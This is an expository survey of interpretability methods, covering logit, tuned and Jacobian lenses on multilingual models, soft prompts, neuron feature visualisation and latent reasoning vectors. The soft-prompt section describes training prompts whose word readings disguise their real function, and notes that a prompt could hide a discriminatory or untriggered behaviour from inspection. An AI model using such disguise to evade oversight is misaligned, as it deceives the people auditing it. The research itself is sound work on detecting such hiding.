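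Many language models learn mostly from English text yet work well in other languages. A simple explanation would be that they translate the input into English, find the answer there and translate it back. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. Llama-2's training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese, although the Chinese text still came to 2.6 billion tokens.

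### From "fleur" to "flower" to 花

One of their prompts lists four French words with their Chinese translations and then gives a fifth, "fleur", for the model to translate. The last layer of Llama-2-7B ranked 花, the Chinese word for flower, first. But when the team used the logit lens to read the middle layers with the model's output vocabulary, the top word was the English "flower".

The team tested this on three tasks: translating a word, repeating a word, and filling a gap in a sentence. At each layer, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of its English equivalent. They needed words that clearly belong to one language, so they couldn't use a token like "an", which is common in English, French and German. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. They then translated these words into other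 languages and dropped any that began with the same token as the English version, which left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

In the largest model, with 80 layers, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the reading | Leading language | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | none | about 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | about 20% |
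| 71–80 | low | Chinese | rises to 30% |

Entropy measures how widely the lens spreads its probability. With 32,000 vocabulary items the maximum is about 15 bits, so the first 40 layers give almost no reading at all. Token energy measures how far an activation h points toward the output vocabulary as a whole:

E(h)² = average of cos²(h, uᵢ) / average of cos²(uᵢ, uⱼ)

Here uᵢ and uⱼ are vocabulary vectors. An energy of 20% means that the average squared cosine between the activation and the vocabulary vectors is 4% of the average among the vocabulary vectors. Most of the activation therefore lies in directions that barely affect the lens's scores, even at layers where the lens assigns "flower" a very high probability.

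For this reason, Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's middle layers work in a "concept space" shared by all languages, rather than translating into English. Because the model learned mostly from English, the concept of a flower is closer to the vector for "flower" than to the one for 花. The last layers then convert the concept into a word of the target language. On this account, English is still a kind of pivot because the concepts are biased toward English meanings, but the model does not form a chain of English words.

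The vocabulary may add to the effect. All the Chinese test words have their own entry in it, but only 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words do. The lens can detect the others only through their first pieces. In the repetition task, Chinese rose together with English, while in the other languages English rose first. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the detour through English is smaller when the vocabulary contains whole words from the language.

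They avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the model's final prediction, which here is Chinese. If a middle layer represented "flower", a well-trained lens would convert it to 花 and erase the signal they were looking for.

### The pivot follows the training text

If the English comes from the training text, a model trained on a different mix of languages should have a different pivot. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* with 166 sets of equivalent words in Japanese, Chinese, French and English. Llama-2 again showed English in its middle layers. Swallow, a version of Llama-2 trained further on mostly Japanese text, showed both English and Japanese. In LLM-jp, which was trained on equal amounts of the two, English almost disappeared when the task was entirely in Japanese. Its middle layers also favoured Japanese when the output was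 Chinese, and English when the output was French.

The models in these comparisons differ in their dictionaries as well as their training, since Llama-2 has 32,000 vocabulary items and LLM-jp has 96,867. But the result of a small additional test is harder to explain by the choice of labels. Zhong and colleagues asked questions whose answers differ between cultures, such as the month in which the Japanese school year starts. The middle layers first gave answers that suited the culture of the pivot language, and later layers moved toward the right answer. If the middle layers had held a neutral representation of the right month, they should have produced that month's English name.

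Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, studied a model trained on a balanced mix of languages. When it translated from English to Chinese, several languages appeared in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which had no role in the task. English was still the strongest, but it was also the input language in this example.

### Changing the activations

All these results rely on the output vocabulary. Schut, Gal and Farquhar make a stronger case for English in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) because they also changed the activations and observed the effect on the text.

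The researchers first applied the logit lens to whole sentences instead of single words. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the words for water, lake and sun appeared in English in the middle layers, while "du" and "le" did not. The researchers then had four models write 720 sentences each and asked GPT-4o whether an English equivalent of each word had appeared among the decoded words. For Mandarin, the share was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the four. They gave no chance rate, and GPT-4o could choose from a list of words, so some matches may be luck. English equivalents appeared much more often for nouns and verbs than for function words, at least in Llama and Aya. A model that first composed the sentence in English would presumably need the function words too.

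In their main intervention, Schut and colleagues added steering vectors to the model's activations to push its output toward a chosen topic and language. They computed the vector for love, for example, by subtracting the activations for sentences about hate from those for sentences about love. A second vector pushed the model toward the desired output language. Topic vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even when the prompt and the output were both in another language. Schut and colleagues argue that if the concept space were truly universal, vectors from every language would work equally well.

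Another possible explanation is that the topic vectors from different languages are all noisy estimates of one shared concept, and the English one is the least noisy because the models are best at English. The vectors were already similar across languages, with cosines of about 0.8.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, provide some support for this explanation. Their method was activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. One run of Llama-2-7B translated "book" from German to Italian, and the other translated "lemon" from French to Chinese. The team copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time:

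| Layer of the patch | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

The activation at the last token thus contains the output language several layers before it contains the concept, so the two can vary separately.

To test whether the model has a separate concept of a book for each language, the team then averaged its activations at the word for "book" across five prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as the input languages. Llama-2 translated the average into Chinese more reliably than it translated an activation from a single prompt. If the five activations were incompatible, averaging them should have produced a useless mixture. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain. Five other models, including Llama-2-70B and Aya-23-8B, also improved with averages across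 languages.

Dumas and colleagues take this as evidence for language-neutral concepts. It rules out a separate, incompatible concept for each language. But if the model converted every word into an English-like form, the five converted vectors would also be nearly the same, and their average would work just as well. The experiment therefore shows that the languages share a representation, but not how close that representation is to English. Schut and colleagues' results also fit a shared representation that leans toward English. When they blended the activations for a question about a capital city asked in two languages, the models' accuracy generally stayed between their accuracy in each language, but they were most likely to answer in English.

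### One activation, three references

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) tests how the choice of reference affects the results. It compares readings of the same activations from the logit lens, the tuned lens and a dictionary whose entries are whole languages. The experiments cover up to 12 models, from GPT-2 to Apertus-8B, and up to 27 languages. The paper ranks the models by how multilingual they are, based on their accuracy on exam questions in 44 groups of languages. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 55%.

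The dictionary of languages is a Gaussian mixture. For each layer, the team collected activations from at most 100 prompts per language and summarised each language as a cluster, with a centre μ and a spread Σ along each direction. A new activation h then gets a probability for every language:

q(French) = N(h; μ_French, Σ_French) / sum of N(h; μ_k, Σ_k) over all languages k

N is the density of the normal distribution, which is highest at a cluster's centre. The reference can return "French" but not "flower". It measures whether an activation resembles those the model computes while reading French, regardless of which words the output matrix would produce.

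The two lenses return words, so the team had to infer the language from them. In translation and similar tasks, they added up the probabilities of the tokens that could begin the right answer in each language. For ordinary text, they generated short continuations from the middle layers and used a separate program to identify their language.

The readings differed most clearly on exam questions in ten languages other than English. In the second half of the network, the logit lens gave English much more probability than the tuned lens or the clusters did. Those two both favoured the language of the question. The gap between the logit lens and the clusters was especially large from 50% to 75% of the way through. The clusters also showed the languages mixing earlier, while the lenses changed mostly in late layers.

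The gap between the logit lens and the clusters was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1-8B, where the logit lens still showed strong English after the clusters had shifted to the language of the question. In Apertus, both references gave English little probability, but their top-ranked languages often differed because the clusters sometimes ranked a third language first.

Bayazit and colleagues show the size of the gap in charts and describe it in words, but don't summarize it in a single number. They also measured how often the lens and the clusters ranked the same language first, using checkpoints from different points in two models' training. Agreement was low throughout for OLMo-2, which was trained mainly on English, and even lower for Apertus. So even when the results for a model seem to settle whether it thinks in English, the lens and the clusters can still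 rank different languages first.

The disagreement appeared in more than one dataset. For a given model and reference, the curves had much the same shape across school subjects and sets of languages. Training models to follow instructions, often with mostly English examples, also changed the curves little.

### How the references can disagree

A two-dimensional example shows how one activation can give such different readings. The first number represents language, negative for English and positive for Chinese, and the second represents the concept of a flower. While reading a Chinese text, the model computes h = (0.5, 10). Its vocabulary contains flower = (−0.6, 0.8) and 花 = (0.8, 0.6), so the English word lies closer to the pure concept, as Wendler and colleagues suggest.

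Suppose the tuned lens has learned to multiply the first number by ten because this brings its readings closer to the final output. Suppose also that, in the clusters, the first number averages −0.5 for English text and 0.5 for Chinese, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for each, and that the second number has the same distribution for both.

| Reference | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 79% | 21% |
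| Tuned lens | 1% | 99% |
| Language clusters | less than 1% | more than 99% |

The activation represents a concept strongly and contains a weak signal for Chinese. In the logit lens, the concept outweighs this signal and favours the English word. The tuned lens amplifies the Chinese signal, and the clusters respond only to differences between the languages.

The tuned lens applies the same correction to every input at a given layer, so it can adapt its output to the target language only if the activation contains some trace of that language. In this example, a Chinese reading is therefore evidence that the target language is recoverable at that layer, but poor evidence against an English pivot, because the lens's training would hide one. Bayazit and colleagues' results fit this concern, since the tuned lens moved probability toward the language of the task and left little for any other.

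The clusters are also biased, because the team built them from the model's activations on text in each language. An activation computed on French text can resemble the French cluster because of the script, the tokens or the recent words, even if the model computes its next word in some other way. The probabilities can also look too certain, because the method treats directions as independent. If each of 100 directions favours French by a factor of only 1.1, together they favour it by almost 14,000 to one. The list of languages also has no entry for "shared by all", so the method must still divide a neutral activation among the languages.

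The variance cutoff could matter even more. Before fitting the clusters, Bayazit and colleagues kept only the directions that account for 98% of the variance. But in some of the layers that Holmström and colleagues tested, classifiers could identify the language only from the remaining 2%. In such a layer, the cutoff would remove the differences between languages, so the clusters would show mixing even if the model kept the languages separate. Refitting the clusters on all directions would be an easy way to check whether any of the 12 models has such layers at the depths where the clusters show mixing.

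Holmström and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian mixture, but with different settings. Their clusters allow directions to vary together, and languages with more tokens get more weight. Two studies that both use a Gaussian mixture can therefore have different dictionaries.

### A test without a dictionary

Nobody can directly observe which language a model uses internally, so Bayazit and colleagues could not determine which reference dictionary was right. They also ran no interventions. Two months later, Qian and Scherrer (2026) ran some in *Language Defaults Before Content*. Their main method, patching, needs no dictionary because the model's later layers turn the inserted activation into text.

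They looked for sentences that a model translates well for one language pair and badly for another, such as Hindi to English and Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing one. To separate language from content, they repeated this with an activation from a different sentence, with the average activation over all successful prompts, and with the average difference in activation between successful and failing prompts.

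In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, patches before layer 15 had almost no effect. At layer 16, all four patches switched the output to English to about the same degree, whichever sentence the activation came from. At layer 17, using the right sentence began to make a difference. On a four-option reading test, patching from the same question raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while patching from a different question levelled off at about 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Most patches toward other languages took effect only around layers 22 to 24, and they rarely worked for close relatives such as Norwegian and Swedish.

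The order was the same in two other models:

| Layer at which the effect begins | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content of the sentence | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Choice between related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |

In Llama, the switch to English happened gradually over several layers, so the first two stages are less distinct. The order of the stages also fits Dumas and colleagues' experiment, in which Italian replaced Chinese before the concept changed. In Gemma, widely used languages in the Latin script switched at about the same depth as English.

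Qian and Scherrer then applied the logit lens to the same prompts in Gemma. For translation from English into Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, the probability of Latin-script tokens stayed near 50% up to layer 15 and reached 81% at layer 17. English function words rose from 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% near the end. For translation into Russian, Cyrillic tokens stayed at or below 10% until layer 23, reached 38% at layer 24 and ended at 97%. The lens and patching results therefore largely agree on the layers where a Latin-script or English default appears and where a more specific language replaces it.

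This is good evidence against the suspicion that the English in logit lens readings is an artifact of the method. But the patches that switched the output to English came from prompts that asked for English, so they show that such a request takes effect by layer 16, not that the model also goes through English when asked for Russian. The evidence that English is the default comes from the late switch to other languages and from the logit lens, and the examples above translate from English sentences, whose words could affect the reading. Qian and Scherrer also patched only one position at a time, so other tokens may contain information about the target language in much earlier layers.

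A learned dictionary would have missed the direction that turns Gemma's output to English. The team tried to rebuild this direction from the 50 most relevant of about 262,000 entries in a sparse autoencoder. These covered 80% of its squared length at layer 13 but only 48% at layer 15, where the direction was starting to take effect. Adding or removing the entries for particular languages produced English in at most 5% of outputs, whereas three of the full patches did so in 76 to 97% of cases.

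### Which part of the English remains

Some of the English signal remains when the reference dictionary changes. In models that learned mostly from English, the middle layers make English output easy to produce. The logit lens detects this, patching shows it in the output, and the steering results also support it. Even the clusters show traces of it. With prompts in other languages, they assigned many of Aya-23's activations to English in some consecutive layers, and they assigned some of Llama-2's to English and some to other languages. In Apertus, when the clusters assigned activations to a language other than the prompt's, that language was almost always not English.

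The evidence does not support the claim that the middle layers as a whole are in English. At many of the layers where the logit lens returns English words, the activation still resembles activations from other text in the input language, and most of it lies outside the directions that the output vocabulary can detect. The measured amount of English also depends heavily on the reference dictionary, most of all in models such as Llama-3.1. A percentage from the logit lens therefore measures how strongly an activation favours English output at that layer, not the share of the model's processing that takes place in English.

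## Learned prompts whose nearest words are arbitrary

In multilingual models, the choice of reference dictionary changed which language seemed to dominate the middle layers. The choice matters even more for vectors learned by gradient descent instead of derived from text, because their nearest words can be unrelated to how the vectors affect a model's behavior.

Soft prompts are the best-studied example. People normally steer a language model by writing an instruction in front of the input. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, instead placed up to 150 new vectors, the soft prompt, in front of the embedded input. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the vectors by gradient descent until the model did the task well. For a T5 model with 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt of five vectors has only 20,480 numbers. At that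 model size, soft prompts worked as well as retraining the whole model.

Soft prompts enter the model where words do, so the input vocabulary is an obvious reference for interpreting them. Lester and colleagues listed the five vocabulary items nearest to each prompt vector by cosine similarity. Many lists were coherent, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%", while the lists for random vectors were not. Prompts trained on a set of yes/no questions, about a fifth of them on nature and science, often had "science" and "technology" among their nearest words.

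However, the words made little sense when read in order. Also, when the team initialised a vector with the embedding of one of the task's answers, that answer often remained among the vector's nearest words after training.

### Making a prompt read as something else

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how far a prompt's nearest words can differ in meaning from what the prompt does. They defined a projection from text to vectors, which looks up each token's embedding, and one from soft prompts to text, which replaces each vector with the token whose embedding has the highest inner product with it.

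They hypothesize that for any model, task and prompt length, there is a small number Δ such that every text of that length has a soft prompt that projects to exactly that text and has a task loss within Δ of the best soft prompt's. The text may be irrelevant to the task or even contradict it.

To find such prompts, the team added a second term to the usual training objective:

loss′(p) = task loss(p) + γ ‖p − e(text)‖² / L

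Here p is the soft prompt, e(text) contains the embeddings of the chosen text, and L is the number of tokens. The second term pulls each vector toward the embedding of the word it should be read as. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary prompt tuning. The team found that γ = 0.01 was a good compromise.

They used GPT-2 large, five classification tasks and 62 texts. Of these, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large text collection. Every prompt, with or without the extra term, started from the embeddings of its text. These are the averages over all texts and three training runs, where an overlap of 100% means that the nearest words reproduce the text:

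| Task | Accuracy, free prompt | Accuracy, constrained prompt | Overlap with the chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes (SST-2) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, 5 classes (SST-5) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics (AGNews) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer (TREC) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to "write down the conclusion you can reach" from two facts. Another prompt classified film reviews about as well as an unconstrained prompt, although its nearest words formed a line of C++ code that keeps a number within a range.

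Forcing the prompt to read as a correct description of the task did not help. The average relative loss of accuracy was about 1.6% with correct descriptions and 1.4% with the unrelated texts.

The evidence for the hypothesis is weaker for very short texts and for contradictory readings. With texts of only four tokens, the overlap fell below 60%. The paper's example of a contradictory reading is an instruction to flip the sentiment of a text, but the team chose the 62 texts to be unrelated to the tasks, not opposed to them. Some imperfect copies also contained a word from the task. In one sentence, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and "terrible" is one of the five answers in that task.

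Khashabi and colleagues built these prompts to mislead, so the experiment doesn't show that the nearest words of an ordinary soft prompt are wrong. The clusters that Lester and colleagues found may well be informative. But a reader who sees only the nearest words cannot tell whether a prompt was built to mislead. A company could sell a soft prompt that ranks job applications, show customers its harmless nearest words, and hide that it discriminates against a minority.

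### How much room one word leaves

A text has only one set of embeddings, but each word is the nearest one to infinitely many vectors. If a word's closest neighbor is at distance r, every vector within r/2 of the word's embedding maps to that word. Khashabi and colleagues prove that such a region exists under any true distance measure. The inner product is not a distance, but it leaves at least as much room, because doubling a vector's length does not change which word has the highest inner product with it. The region of any word that ranks first for some vector therefore extends outward without limit.

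The model can respond differently to two vectors that have the same nearest word. Suppose the vocabulary is film = (1, 0) and code = (0, 1). The nearest word to both (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) is "film", but a layer that depends on the sign of the second number responds to them in opposite ways.

Real prompts have far more room to vary without changing their nearest words. A 14-token soft prompt for GPT-2 large has 17,920 numbers. Its nearest-word reading consists of 14 choices from 50,257 items, so it can carry at most 219 bits, about as much as seven of those numbers stored at 32-bit precision.

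Khashabi and colleagues also suggest depth as an explanation, since every later layer can build on a small difference at the input. Consistent with this, the loss of accuracy on SST-2 fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. But the larger models have both more layers and longer vectors, so the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, report that replacing a soft prompt with its nearest words loses all of its benefit. They then searched directly for prompts made of real words, which need no translation from vectors to text. The best five-word prompt for SST-2 was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", with 81% accuracy. When they also rewarded text to which a language model assigns high probability, accuracy fell to 71% and the prompt became "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely".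 Models also respond to word sequences that mean nothing to people, so even an exact reading of a prompt can be useless as an explanation.

### Inputs that excite a BERT neuron

A vector's nearest word can be uninformative even when nobody has pushed the vector toward the wrong words. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) used gradient ascent to find the input that most strongly activates a single neuron. In image models, the same technique produces pictures of stripes or textures that show what a neuron responds to. For BERT, they optimised one input vector for each of 924 neurons and compared each vector with the embeddings of all 30,522 vocabulary items. They also ran every item through the model to find the one that activated each neuron most strongly.

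The optimised inputs produced a mean activation of 42.5, about 33 times the 1.28 for the best real word. Their mean cosine with the closest word was only 0.124, which is below the cosine in the same space between "sofa" and "couch" (0.67) and even between "sofa" and "unit" (0.15). For 99.7% of the neurons, the word closest to the optimised input was not the word that activated the neuron most.

The figure of 0.124 is no better than chance. The earlier estimate for random directions implies that the best of 30,522 entries in 768 dimensions should reach a cosine of about 0.15 by chance. The optimised inputs fall below that, which fits the team's observation that they lie in a different part of the space from the words. One neuron's closest words were "triple", "slightest" and "serie".

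The method did better when the neurons were chosen using a known word. For each of 100 words, the team selected the neurons that the word activated most relative to their maximum, and optimised one input for the whole group. The closest vocabulary item was the original word in 67% of cases with 250 neurons, and in none with 10. The test is somewhat circular because the word determined which neurons were used, but it shows that a nearest-word reading can succeed.

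Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons do not encode words. The experiment cannot rule out another explanation they mention, that the optimised inputs are adversarial and exploit a part of the space that BERT never encounters in use. If so, the factor of 33 would be weak evidence about what the neuron does with ordinary text.

### Letting the model describe the prompt

Newer methods use a language model to describe the whole soft prompt at once. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, ran a soft prompt through a model, copied its activations at one layer into a second run, and had the model continue a list of task descriptions. Their method, InSPEcT, often named the task and its classes correctly, and the descriptions became more accurate as the prompts got better at their tasks. The results depend heavily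 on the choice of source and target layers. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, found that most of the 1,024 layer pairs in Llama-3.1-8B gave nonsense, so they had to pick the best pair using tasks whose descriptions they already knew.

Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained a copy of the model to translate soft prompts into text, using 539 tasks with known instructions. They then used each translation as a prompt for a new task. The translations achieved 32% of the soft prompts' performance, measured by overlap with the correct outputs, compared with 13% for InSPEcT. Much of the shortfall may not be due to translation errors, since the original instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, while the soft prompts averaged about 0.7. A description of the task leaves out most of what the soft prompt contributes, such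 as the exact form of the answers.

The translator's mistakes are also harder to spot than gibberish because they can be fluent and specific. For example, it described a prompt for rating film reviews as one that sorts sentences into "INVITATION", "RETWEET" and "INFO", which has nothing to do with the task.

Researchers can detect such errors by replacing the vector with the description and measuring the model's behaviour. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) call this plug-in evaluation in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They taught Gemma-3-4B new words by training one vector for each of seven concepts, such as flattery or short answers, and asked the model what each word meant. On average, the vectors closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. The model's own longer descriptions closed 83%, and the best single synonym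 closed 39%.

Some descriptions did worse than the averages suggest. For a vector that made the model use the word "like" more often, the description closed only 32% of the gap. Others worked but looked wrong. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant a one-sentence answer, and asking for "a lack answer" cut its responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. A human judge would probably have rejected that label.

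Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, made this kind of test part of the search. They told a model to love a certain animal, had it write number sequences, and tried to recover the instruction from the numbers. Their method, SALVE, trains a soft prompt on the sequences and asks the model to state it in words, one sentence at a time. At each step, SALVE keeps the candidates that best predict the sequences when used as a prompt. The recovered text named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven methods that searched for a text without asking the model to describe a soft prompt never named the animal, although some found gibberish that predicted the numbers nearly as well.

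This is the best result so far, but the case was favourable because the numbers came from a written instruction, so a sentence that explained them was certain to exist. An ordinary soft prompt may have no such sentence.

Verbalisation avoids the assumption that each vector stands for one word, but many different prompts must still share each description. Someone could presumably also train a soft prompt to do one thing and make the model describe it as doing another, by adding a term for the description to the objective, as Khashabi and colleagues did for the nearest words. Plug-in evaluation would reveal that a description fails to reproduce the known behaviour, but not that the prompt has a hidden behaviour the test inputs never trigger.

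### Reasoning vectors that do read as words

Some models reason by feeding their last-layer activation back in as the next input, without writing out intermediate steps. Reading vectors through the vocabulary has worked much better for these models. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) used the output vocabulary to read vectors in small models trained with two such methods, Coconut and CODI. For a problem about three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus, the top readings included 30, 40 and 70, the two subtotals and the answer.

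Across the models, a complete correct solution appeared among the top ten words in 65 to 93% of correctly answered problems, while solutions from other problems appeared in 2 to 8%. This comparison favors the correct solutions, because the search could take numbers from the question, and solutions to other problems mostly need different numbers. When the search could not take numbers from the question, the rate for correct solutions fell to between 8 and 17% in three of the four models.

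In a second, more convincing test, Dilgren and Wiegreffe changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed to the new correct value. For Coconut with GPT-2, every step of a solution passed all three such checks in 67% of correctly answered problems. The decoded results therefore follow the calculation, but this does not prove that the model uses the vectors they were decoded from.

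On some tasks, a Coconut model doesn't need its reasoning vectors. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) removed these vectors from models that had started as ordinary language models, and accuracy on logic puzzles fell by at most one percentage point. The logit lens had shown the final answer from the first vector onward, so the models had apparently computed it while processing the question. In a two-layer model trained on the puzzles from scratch, removing the vectors cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%.

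The vocabulary suits these vectors better than it suits soft prompts, for at least two reasons. The vectors come from the last layer, whose output the model normally compares with the vocabulary, and both methods train on written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that this training on written solutions may explain their results. If a model learned to reason in vectors without written steps to imitate, its training might do as little as prompt tuning to keep those vectors close to meaningful words.

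## The Jacobian lens, which adapts the vocabulary to each layer

An activation from the middle of the network still has to pass through many layers, and those layers can change which direction stands for which word. The Jacobian lens estimates this change and builds it into the dictionary, so each layer gets its own vector for every vocabulary item. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and tested it mainly on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

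### From derivatives to a dictionary

A tiny change to one number in an activation at layer ℓ slightly changes the final-layer activations at that position and at later positions. The Jacobian matrix contains the derivatives, which are the rates at which each number in a final activation changes with each number in the layer-ℓ activation.

On a single prompt, this matrix reflects both the model's general readiness to say a word and what that particular text does with it. To isolate the general part, the team averaged the matrix over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, over every position t, and over every present or later position t′:

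J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts, t and t′ ≥ t

JacobianLens_ℓ(h) = LogitLens(J_ℓ h)

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the second formula is the logit lens. The logit lens therefore assumes that the later layers, on average, leave an activation unchanged. This is almost true near the end of the network, where the two lenses agree closely. In practice, the team took the derivatives one layer before the end, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readings.

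Suppose the output vectors are dog = (1, 0) and car = (0, 1), and the later layers on average swap an activation's two numbers. The logit lens reads the activation (0.2, 0.9) as "car". The Jacobian lens applies the swap first, which gives (0.9, 0.2), so it reads the activation as "dog". The same result comes from leaving the activation unchanged and giving each word with output vector u the entry J_ℓᵀ u, which for dog is (0, 1). As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out, the final rescaling divides all scores by the same number. The ranking therefore depends only on the inner product of the activation with each entry.

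### Why not the tuned lens?

Gurnee and colleagues object that the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final prediction, captures correlations instead of causes and tends to show the answer in place of the intermediate steps. On one prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "color" in the earlier middle layers, then "Mars", then the answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network onward. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but it returned word fragments in layers before the 58% point.

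A simple calculation shows that the two kinds of fitting can give different readings of the same activation. Suppose one text in ten is about a spider, and one number in the activation, s, is 1 in those texts and 0 in the others. The later layers use s as the score for "spider". Their score for "eight" is 4 × max(0, s − 0.5), which is 2 in the spider texts and 0 elsewhere. A line fitted to these data has a slope of 2 for "eight" and 1 for "spider", so its reading of a spider activation is "eight". The derivative of the score for "eight" is 4 in the spider texts and 0 in the rest, which averages to 0.4. This is less than the derivative of 1 for "spider", so the averaged Jacobian's reading is "spider". A Jacobian computed on a spider text alone would have given "eight", so the lens gives "spider" here only because it also averages over unrelated texts.

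*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, gives a similar explanation. Regression picks up whatever the model usually computes from a concept, while an infinitesimal change is too small to trigger that computation.

The advantage depends on how the activations are distributed. If they followed a normal distribution, then by Stein's lemma the average derivative would equal the regression coefficient for the same target, and the choice between them would not matter. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses this connection to relate the Jacobian lens to the best linear reading, and attributes the differences to nonlinear computation and non-normal activations. A concept absent from most texts, like the spider, has a clearly non-normal distribution.

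To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked these words highest in every set. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and word associations, and substantial for translation, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last, and found almost none of the words for associations and rhymes. When the researchers removed each lens's direction for the word from the activation on the two-step questions, the output changed about twice as much with the Jacobian lens as with the others.

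The order reverses when the task is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is then best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, however, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and the lens's advantage came almost entirely from the added vector b_ℓ, which is the same for every input and so does not depend on the activation.

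It is less clear how much of the Jacobian lens's own advantage comes from the derivatives. The outside reviewer notes that versions restricted to the current position do only slightly better than the logit lens on these tests, and concludes that most of the advantage comes from counting effects on later words. The number of texts matters little, since ten were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat both other lenses.

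### More entries than dimensions

A vocabulary has many more items than an activation has dimensions, so combinations of lens vectors can usually reproduce any activation exactly, and in infinitely many ways. The earlier dog, car and tram example had the same ambiguity, with three entries in two dimensions. Without a further rule for choosing among these combinations, the amount of "spider" in an activation is undefined.

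Gurnee and colleagues approximate an activation with a weighted sum of only a few entries, with no negative weights. They use a search procedure called gradient pursuit to look for the k entries whose sum comes closest to the activation. Like an SAE, this procedure tends to leave out near-synonyms of entries it has already chosen.

To set the limit for k, the team added entries until the next one improved the approximation by less than a random direction would. In the middle layers this happened at about 25 entries in the median case, and in the first third of the network it happened almost immediately. The chosen entries explained at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

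The figure of 25 would probably be lower with a stricter baseline, because activations are concentrated in a small part of the space that random directions mostly miss. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compared the lens's directions with both random directions and principal components, which follow the largest variation in the activations. The lens's directions had more consistent effects than random directions in every model. But the principal components were surprisingly strong, and in Qwen3-14B they matched the lens in magnitude after the fifth direction.

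### Swapping a small part of a concept

To test whether the model uses what the lens finds, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before the model answered, they swapped the amounts of two lens vectors in its activations, such as those for soccer and rugby, and left everything else unchanged. The model then named rugby instead of soccer.

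They next built a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated this concept vector with 16 lens entries. The approximation held a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance, and the remainder held the other 93% or so. Finally, they repeated the swaps along each part, scaled to the same length:

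| Direction of the swap | Target word among the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors themselves | 88% |
| Part of the concept vector covered by lens entries | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

Much of this follows from how the team made the lens. The entry for "rugby" is the direction that, on average, raises the score of "rugby" most per unit of length, so adding it should make the model more likely to say "rugby". The remainder is what is left after the procedure removes such directions.

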